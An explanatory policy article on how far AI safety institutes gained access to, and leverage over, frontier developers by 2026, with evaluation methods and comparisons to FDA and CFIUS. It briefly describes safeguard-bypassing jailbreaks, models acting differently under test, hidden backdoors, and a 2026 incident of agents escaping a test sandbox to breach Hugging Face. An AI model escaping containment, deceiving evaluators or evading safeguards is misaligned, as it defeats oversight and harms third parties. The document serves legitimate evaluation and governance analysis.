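# Did government AI safety institutes become less dependent on AI developers by 2026?

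## What are AI safety institutes, and where did they start?

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Dangerous capabilities include breaking into computer networks and helping someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, and the United Kingdom launched its own the next day.

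The UK and US institutes have both changed their names since they were founded. The British body, UK AISI, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the government website. The US institute, which is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was known as CAISSI by October 2026. An international network, now known as NAAIMES, has linked such institutes since November 2024. Its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

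Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, run only on computers that their developers control, so an institute that wants to test one before its public release has to ask the developer for access. That access is consent-dependent if the developer can legally refuse or later stop cooperating. How far institutes had moved away from consent-dependent access by the end of 2026 depends on what they can test, what they have a legal right to see, and what other parts of the same state can force a company to do. Progress on one of these does not necessarily bring progress on the others.

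### How a model evaluation works

To test whether a new model could help an attacker break into a company's network, an institute first defines what it will measure. Finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it are different skills, and NAAIMES advises testers to define such components before running any tests and to measure each one separately.

Next, testers need test items, which are questions with known answers or tasks with results that someone can check. They often use a public benchmark, which is a ready-made set of items. If the model trained on those items, its score will be too high, so some testers keep their questions or answers private. A benchmark can also become so easy that every leading model scores near the top, and testers can no longer use it to tell the models apart.

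A test harness is the software that runs an evaluation. It sends each item to the model, handles errors and logs the replies. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are two examples. If a task requires running code, testers confine the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems.

The first results may understate what the model can do, because a poor prompt produces poor answers. Testers therefore adjust the prompt's wording, the settings and how much the model reasons before it answers, a stage called capability elicitation. If they tune the prompt on the same items that produce the final score, that score will be inflated. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using two to five items for a first look and 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run.

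Testers can score answers mechanically when they are plainly right or wrong. For open-ended answers, they often use a second language model as the judge, give it a marking scheme and compare a sample of its marks with those of human graders. They also run each item several times, since the same prompt can produce different replies. The result depends heavily on how they combine those attempts. If a model solves a task on 10 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The higher figure matters more if an attacker can easily keep trying.

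To interpret a score, testers also compare the model with human specialists, earlier models, or both. A score of 10 per cent may be alarming on a test where specialists score 12 per cent, but trivial where they score 90. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide from the US institute in January 2026, treats analysing and reporting results as a separate stage of the work.

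These automated tests are broad but fairly shallow. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* pairs them with two slower methods. In red-teaming, experts spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards. In human uplift studies, researchers compare what people could do with the model's help to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search.

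None of these methods can certify a model as safe. A model may find the answers online or exploit a bug in the scoring, and it may behave differently when the input contains signs of a test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, which draws on interviews with dozens of people who work on evaluations, concludes that evaluations are not enough to establish that a model, or a product built on it, is safe in real-world conditions. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, said that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe".

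### What a tester needs from a developer

The most basic thing testers need is access to the model before its release. If they have to wait for the public product, they can find dangers only once users can too, and they must test the model through any filters and usage limits the company applies to ordinary customers. Being able to ask the model questions and read its answers before release is enough to find many dangerous capabilities and many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards.

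When a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Developers can resolve this by supplying a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse, and switching off the filters around it. Testing that version shows how capable the model is without these safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that repeating the tests with the filters on shows how much protection they add. It also says that the model's written-out reasoning, if the developer reveals it, can help testers distinguish a refusal from an inability to answer.

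Limits on how much testers can use a model affect how reliable their results are. On 100 independent tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks, and repeated attempts at each task multiply the number of runs again. Testers who have only a week or so mostly run the tests they already have, while more time lets them build new tests and rerun the ones that failed. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the developer Anthropic, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

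Technical documentation makes other kinds of findings possible. A tester can use details of the training data to look for the source of a problem, and the company's own test results to check its claims and concentrate on what it missed. Summaries are a weak substitute. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, once had to rely on OpenAI's statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones.

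Finally there are the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave this debate its usual vocabulary, taken largely from software testing. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour), and lets the tester train it further. "Outside-the-box" access is the paper's term for access to documents, data and source code.

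Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, while an outsider has to guess. Testers can also learn from training the model further, because a small number of harmful examples can undo most of its safety training and bring back abilities that seemed to have gone. The paper also points out that people developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, using a model whose weights anyone can download. This shows the value of access to a model's internals, but also that testers can sometimes use a different model's internals instead.

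The evidence is thinner for the models that institutes care about most. The calculation works better on images than on text, and the paper accepts that methods for reading a model's internal states are still immature. Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model by January 2026, so the expected benefits are inferred from work with open models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, since it shows how the system behaves and exposes less of the company's property. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary but insufficient.

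More recently, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tried to quantify the trade-off by training small neural networks as auditors and varying their access to the target model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their size. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating bias in 1,650 simple classifiers, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. When the auditors tried to detect lies by four open-weight language models, most of the benefit came from the first level of internal access, and deeper access did not always help with types of lie that were absent from the auditor's training.

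Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company reluctant to open its model to testers could sometimes offer more data or computing power instead. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. They give the example of backdoors, hidden triggers that are very hard to find from outside the model, however much documentation the tester has. Both groups can be right, because how well one kind of access replaces another depends on the task. But none of the three experiments measured help with weapons or hacking, so they offer an institute little guidance on what access it could safely give up in its main work.

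Companies have reasons to limit testers' access to their models. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a list of its weak points would help an attacker. Remote tools that run a tester's analysis without releasing the weights, secure rooms on company premises, and confidentiality agreements can reduce these risks. Developers have mostly chosen which of these to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often black-box only and dependent on developers' discretion.

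In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had discretion to remove any non-public information from their report.

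### The starting position in 2023

Governments first relied on promises from AI companies. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, signed by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), the commitments included internal and external security testing before release and sharing information with governments. A legal summary on JD Supra noted that they were non-binding and covered only models more powerful than the best then available. The US did not yet have an institute to do the external testing, so companies could choose their own testers.

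Leading companies had separately promised the British prime minister that they would give "priority access" to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had announced in April with £100 million in funding.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, placed a binding duty on developers of certain large models to share test results with the federal government, as Casper and colleagues note. The order did not entitle government testers to run their own tests.

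Days later the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration there, according to the UK AI Safety Institute. Ten countries and the European Union, but not China, reached the understanding on testing with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out what they agreed. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged that they had an increasing role in ensuring that external evaluations took place before and after deployment.

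The UK government's press release presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their own models. The statement's wording supports a more modest reading, because it does not name any models, set a deadline, specify the kind of access or attach any consequence to a refusal. It also describes each government's role in terms of models "developed within their countries", under local law, which was awkward for Britain because most of the companies present were American.

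The institutes were set up on the same terms. The UK government turned the Taskforce into UK AISI and stated in its founding paper that the new body was not a regulator and would have no responsibility for release decisions. It acknowledged that the institute's research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", and ministers said only that they would seek to have the companies' earlier pledge extended to it. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) tasked its institute with developing testing standards and providing environments where researchers could evaluate models. Rappler reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the summit that "the private sector must step up".

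Neither the British nor the American institute had a statutory right to examine AI models. The British institute was based on a policy paper. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* records that the American institute was established at President Biden's direction. It was part of NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate AI companies. The American institute therefore needed agreements with developers to access unreleased models, and the first of these came in 2024.

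### How a regulator differs from a testing body

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Like the British and American institutes, it can consider test results, but it is also responsible for enforcing the Act, which was still a draft when those institutes opened.

A developer that turns away a testing body breaks no rule, and the testing body then has no findings to report. A regulator, however, enforces duties that the law already places on the company, so refusing can be an offence and carry a penalty. A regulator also doesn't have to run every test itself, because it can require documents from the company and judge those.

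Legal duties can still be vague about what a tester should receive. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues wrote their classification of access partly because the code does not define that term. A regulator's leverage over a developer therefore depends on what the regulator can see and learn, what penalties it can impose, and what leaving the market would cost the company.

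## How can a state's leverage over developers be measured?

Leverage is a state's ability to change what a developer does. It differs from capacity, which is what government testers could find out if they had access to the model, and from legal authority, which is what the law lets officials demand. An institute may have excellent engineers but no legal rights, and a regulator may have the right to inspect models but nobody able to test them. Either might still influence a developer that values the testers' findings or fears a fine, but neither capacity nor authority guarantees leverage.

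Four questions help to locate a state's leverage:

- **Access:** can the state examine a model that the developer would rather withhold?
- **Information:** can it learn of incidents and risks that the developer has not volunteered?
- **Sanctions:** what can it do to a developer that refuses?
- **Exit:** what does refusing or leaving cost the developer?

A government can have access to a model but lack information about it. For example, it may test a model before release and never hear about an accident that the model caused inside the company. Sanctions, which officials impose, also differ from the losses from exit, which include everything the developer gives up by leaving, such as customers in a market it can no longer serve.

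### A scale from 0 to 3

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 3. The scale is this reference's own, not an established index.

| Score | Access and information | Sanctions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides what to show or tell | The state can do nothing to a company that refuses | Refusing or leaving costs almost nothing |
| 1 | The company has agreed, but can lawfully withdraw | The company has accepted a penalty that it can escape by lawfully leaving the agreement | It costs reputation, goodwill or benefits to which the company had no legal right |
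| 2 | The law obliges the company, but the power is untested | The law provides a penalty that the state has not yet imposed | The law would shut the company out of a market or bind it after it leaves, but no company has yet borne that cost |
| 3 | The state has used the power on an unwilling company | The state has penalised an unwilling company | An unwilling company has borne that cost |

The four scores should stay separate, because an average would hide the most useful facts. For example, a state that can fine a company heavily but has no access to its models may not know when to fine it. It also matters which body holds the power, because a trade ministry that can block a developer's exports gives the state leverage, but the AI safety institute still may not have access to the developer's model.

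The exit column draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm or organisation they rely on gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice), and loyalty makes them slower to leave. If leaving is easy, fewer people complain, but a complaint from someone who could plausibly leave is harder to ignore. Similarly, a developer that could easily launch its model elsewhere may win softer terms from a government without moving. Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) argues that businesses also have power because governments need them to invest and hire, so officials may avoid upsetting them even when nobody has made a threat.

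The text of a law is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would leave a market. That decision also depends on how much the developer earns there, whether it could serve the same customers from abroad, and whether the government has already made concessions to keep it.

### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. It gained this power in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 patients. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*, Congress then required manufacturers for the first time to provide evidence that a drug was safe before marketing it.

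Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The company has to submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's composition, a description of how it makes the drug, and any samples the government requires. The government must refuse approval if the studies show that the drug is unsafe, or if it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe". Withholding information therefore keeps a drug off the market, but it doesn't stop an AI developer under a voluntary arrangement from releasing a model.

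The FDA's powers also cover the periods before and after approval. Officials can halt a clinical trial at any time if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. They can withdraw an approval if the company refuses to let them see required records, and the Secretary of Health can suspend one immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health. The company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court, but the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court decides otherwise.

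The FDA uses these powers routinely. In 2025 its drug centre approved 46 novel drugs and sent 19 letters declining to approve 18 others in their current form, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Of the 46 approved drugs, 39 were approved on the first attempt. The other seven needed at least one more round, in which the company typically submits more information. The FDA has also published 89 earlier refusal letters for applications that were still pending or companies had withdrawn.

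Drug approval scores 3 for sanctions, because the FDA has kept products off the market against their makers' wishes. It scores 3 for exit, because a company that withdraws its application gives up US sales of that drug. It scores 3 for information, because the FDA can withhold approval until the company supplies the missing information. It scores at least 2 for access. The law entitles officials to samples and records, but the FDA's annual totals do not separate companies that withheld them from companies with weak evidence.

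An approval rule like this would be harder to apply to AI models than to drugs. Drug law defines good evidence of effectiveness as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, but AI evaluators have not agreed on a set of tests that would establish a model's safety.

### Agreements with CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. Its work is more comparable to AI testing agreements because much of it is negotiating with companies.

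Most companies notify CFIUS of their deals voluntarily, because a deal that clears the process is normally safe from later review. CFIUS can also examine deals that nobody has reported. According to its annual report for 2025, it investigated 90 such deals, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. A review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can take another 45. If serious concerns remain, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who can prohibit it or order the investor to sell.

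Companies that want to avoid this outcome can agree to conditions. The U.S. Code requires CFIUS to consider whether an agreement is reasonably calculated to be effective, to allow for verifiable compliance, and to enable monitoring and enforcement. In practice, an agreement is effective if it would remove the risk, verifiable if an outsider can check its promises, monitorable if someone has the means to keep checking, and enforceable if a breach has consequences. When judging effectiveness, the Department of Justice, a member of the committee, considers what motivates the deal and what incentives the parties have.

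The law makes these tests fairly concrete by requiring CFIUS to have a compliance plan for each agreement. The plan names the responsible agency, sets how often reviews take place and explains what will happen if the company stops cooperating. A company often has to appoint a security officer, and CFIUS expects that officer to be available to meet officials with no one else from the company present. Government monitors may also have inspection rights. In 2025 they made 40 site visits, interviewing staff and inspecting records and systems.

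CFIUS has punished companies that broke their agreements. T-Mobile signed one in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. In 2024, CFIUS imposed a $60 million penalty on the company because, according to CFIUS, it had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of the incidents promptly. In another case that year, the parties failed to move sensitive assets as promised. They accepted an $18 million penalty, and the foreign buyer agreed to give up its interest in a subsidiary.

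CFIUS can impose conditions even on a company that has abandoned a deal, and its agreements bind whoever later takes over the company's obligations. In 2025 it made agreements to address the remaining risks from two abandoned transactions. That year the president also issued an order, covering two notices, that prohibited a purchase and required a divestment.

On this record, CFIUS scores 3 for information, sanctions and exit. It scores at least 2 for access, because its inspection rights are enforceable but no published case involves a company that tried to keep inspectors out. These scores apply only where CFIUS has jurisdiction, which excludes American developers with no relevant foreign investor, however dangerous their models might be.

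The committee's history also shows why the scale separates untested powers from used ones. CFIUS dates from 1975, but the earliest penalty on its published list is from 2018. The law firm Willkie (2024) cites a Treasury statement that CFIUS issued three times more penalties in 2023 and the first part of 2024 than in its nearly 50 previous years. A company thinking of breaking its agreement can now look at T-Mobile's penalty, whereas before 2018 it had no listed penalty to consider.

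A power can also work without being used. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and the loss of a licence at the top. The book argues that regulators who could impose severe penalties can rely mostly on persuasion. The scale therefore counts whether the state has ever used a power on an unwilling company, not how often. It still underrates a threat so credible that no company ever defies it, because that power would stay at 2.

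### The 2023 baseline

The promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 are the baseline for later comparisons. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

**Access scores 0.** The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the commitments, calls for external red-teaming that draws on "independent domain experts" but does not promise government testers access to any model.

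**Information** scores 1 because the companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing information, though they also promised to publish reports on significant new models. They could lawfully stop at any time. Under the July text, a company behind the leaders might release a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

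**Sanctions score 0** because the document contains no penalty for refusing or for breaking a promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that falsely claimed to be keeping its commitments might have been at risk. A company that openly withdrew would not have deceived anyone.

**Exit scores 1.** A company would have faced some bad publicity for leaving, and probably less for staying on the list and quietly doing nothing.

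The White House commitments also do badly on the four CFIUS tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in documents the 16 signatories published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

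These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company might have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. But without disclosure, outsiders could not tell a company that kept a promise from one that ignored it, so the commitments fail the test of verifiability. Wang and colleagues also found that nobody had created a mechanism for monitoring the promises, and they describe the wording as often too vague to show what would count as keeping them.

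A former CFIUS official makes a similar point about wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, which applies CFIUS's tests to the White House accord of September 2026. Government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. Parts of the 2023 text are firmer, such as the statement that companies "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property. Firm wording makes a breach easier to identify, but the White House still had no penalty to impose.

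| Arrangement | Access | Information | Sanctions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 voluntary commitments | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| FDA drug approval | At least 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CFIUS, within its jurisdiction | At least 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two other arrangements from 2023 would each score slightly higher on one dimension. The separate promise to give the British Taskforce "priority access" would score 1 for access. The reporting duty in President Biden's executive order raised the information score to 2 for the developers it covered. The score returned to 1 when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

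### Hard cases

In 2025, lapses in government funding made CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, pause the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total and left its member agencies short of staff. Its legal authority did not change, but it had much less capacity to use it. Site visits also fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reads this as a return to the historical range after a surge, but asks whether companies will keep complying if inspections decline. The committee also has more agreements to monitor, since the number of active ones rose roughly fourfold in a decade, according to the GAO, the congressional audit office.

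A new power that nobody has the staff to use scores 2, with the staff shortage noted beside the score. A power that officials have already used keeps its 3 while the law remains in force, but the date of its last use should also be noted. A developer will worry less about a power last used ten years ago by a team that no longer exists than about one used last month.

Companies sometimes consent under threat, as in almost every CFIUS agreement, which they sign knowing that the president could block their deal. The score depends on what would happen if the company withdrew its consent. If officials have a legal power to carry out the threat, access scores 2, or 3 once they have used that power. If the threat is only a hostile speech or a worse relationship with the government, access remains at 1 and the pressure counts towards the cost of exit.

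Proposed legislation does not raise a score until it becomes law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the companies' commitments "an important bridge to government action". The companies may well have signed partly because they expected regulation, but they could have withdrawn without breaking any law before it was enacted.

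Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an institute can download and test the model without asking, and the developer cannot take back the copies. Testers can learn significantly more this way, but the access score does not rise because it covers only access to models the developer would rather withhold. The institute also gains no power over the release, which has already happened. If the company keeps its next model closed, the institute will have to ask for access.

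Some developers give testers early access because it reassures customers or because their staff believe in it. An institute may learn more from such a company than a regulator learns from a reluctant one. The arrangement still scores 0 on the scale, or 1 if the company has made an agreement, because the company can end the access when its interests change.

Reputation is also difficult to count as leverage, because leverage requires a change in behaviour. The six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and may have been doing much of this work before they signed any commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed as a result. When FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under the new administration, Inflection said its commitments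 remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

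## What did the US testing agreements secure?

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced the US institute's first agreements with developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Until then, the institute had relied partly on its British counterpart, UK AISI. According to MeriTalk, it received UK AISI's results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024.

### The agreements of August 2024

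NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes two memoranda of understanding. Each sets up a framework for the institute to receive a company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with UK AISI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the arrangement "pre-release testing of our future models" in a post that SC Media quoted.

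FedScoop noted that the new agreements went further than the 2023 White House commitments because they allowed the government to review models. The government's access to these two companies' models rose from 0 to 1 on the scale from 0 to 3.

NIST's announcement summarises the memoranda but does not reproduce them. It does not say which models count as "major", how long before release the institute would receive them, or whether developers would switch off their safeguards for the tests. It also does not mention any duty for developers to wait for the results before releasing a model or to act on them, or any procedure for ending an agreement.

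Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company could therefore have released a model halfway through testing without breaking the law, and the institute could not have gone to court to keep its access, whatever notice the memoranda specified. The institute also had no obligation to test every model it was offered. A company that left would mainly have lost goodwill, which scores 1 for exit.

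### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Two joint tests with UK AISI followed within four months. The first covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the second covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Their developers have long since replaced both models, but the test reports show in some detail what the 2024 agreements gave the testers.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four areas of testing: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists the same areas except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they discussed their methods and what the findings meant. Both summaries describe the period of access as "limited" without giving its length.

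For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent, meaning it could take a series of actions with software tools. Their program sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replied with a command, and the program ran it in a sandbox and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Testers need only black-box access for this.

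The US institute tested hacking with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. The fastest human team took under ten minutes on some challenges and many hours on others. In the o1 test, each model had ten attempts at every challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. UK AISI used its own selection of 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and sorted them by the skill they required.

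The table compares each model's score with that of the best comparison model in the same test.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
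| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Sonnet trailed by one challenge, solving 13 of 40 (32.5%) against 14 (35%), on a test with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The result for o1 is a little firmer. It solved 18 challenges, including all those that any comparison model solved and three cryptography problems that none of them did. With only one attempt per challenge, the gap was smaller, at 35% for o1 against 30% for the best of the others.

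Scores from the two tests are also hard to compare. Sonnet averaged 57% on the machine-learning tasks in the first test. The comparison models in the second test included Sonnet, yet the best of them averaged 49%. Unless the US institute left Sonnet out of that comparison, something about the set-up had changed. The o1 results are inconsistent too. For o1 on the "apprentice" challenges, the table uses the 46% given in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), whereas NIST's summary gives 36%. o1 matched the best earlier model by the first figure but was clearly behind it by the second.

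In biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. When testers gave it bioinformatics software, however, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, which testers would have missed if they had tried only the bare model. UK AISI also tested both models in biology but chose not to publish its findings.

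The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks against Sonnet's safeguards, and most of them worked. UK AISI also used private jailbreaks and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. NIST cautioned that such results alone cannot show how risky a model is, because a company may have other defences against misuse.

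OpenAI gave the institutes access to o1 before its release, but to an early version without the full set of protections it planned to release. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors and reran the full set of tests, but they thought a version better at using tools might score higher. The trouble with tools could help explain why o1 did much worse than the best comparison model at software engineering.

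In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and said nobody should take them as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. They expected users to discover better techniques than the testers had found in the time available. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so the scores might understate what a determined user could achieve. They wrote that more time and money would allow firmer conclusions.

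Both companies received the findings before they released their models. NIST published its summary of the Sonnet tests four weeks after that model's release, and its summary of the o1 tests 13 days after release. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the model's safety report, mentioned the institutes' tests but did not include the results. Neither of NIST's summaries mentions a delay or any change that a company made because of the tests. Anthropic released Sonnet even though both institutes had repeatedly broken its safeguards, and nothing in the agreement as NIST described it prevented the release.

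Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the o1 hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. This gave the small institute much more expertise, but none of the agencies' legal powers.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

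For most of this period, developers also faced compulsory requirements, whether or not they had signed an agreement. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies.

Section 4.2 of the order covered companies that were developing, or showed they intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security. They had to tell the government about their current and planned training, including how they protected it from attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, how the model performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the dangers.

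The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over a model's entire training. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. These figures were interim, and the order left the Commerce Department to set and update the technical conditions.

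In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly schedule never took effect.

The reporting duty was narrower than the testing agreements in one way, because officials received only the company's account of its own tests. But it also applied to companies that had no agreement with the institute at the time, such as Google, Microsoft and xAI. It covered things that tests of a finished model cannot reveal, such as a training run that had not yet started or weak security around the weights. Anyone who wilfully withholds information demanded under the Act risks a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, or up to a year in prison, which might worry its executives.

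After the revocation, the federal government had to rely on companies to volunteer this information unless it found another legal basis for demanding it. Biden had created the reporting duty by executive order and Congress had not written it into law, so the next president could remove it in a day. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of administration, even though NIST had presented them as building on Biden's order.

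### From safety institute to CAISI

The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and promised that they would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

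The new mission still included testing. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and would also assess foreign models and look for hidden malicious behaviour in them. CAISI also had two tasks that would be unusual for a regulator: serving as industry's main point of contact in the government, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries.

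The core technical work changed less than the language. Hacking and biology remained central to the tests, as they had been in 2024. The old agreements had also been voluntary. The administration ruled out a move towards compulsory testing, which the institute had never had the power to impose.

By September 2025 the companies were describing much closer cooperation than the 2024 reports had shown. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse a model, before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also gave the testers details of how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores for each message. With this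 information, a tester can see how close an attack came to succeeding and adjust it, while an ordinary user would see only a refusal.

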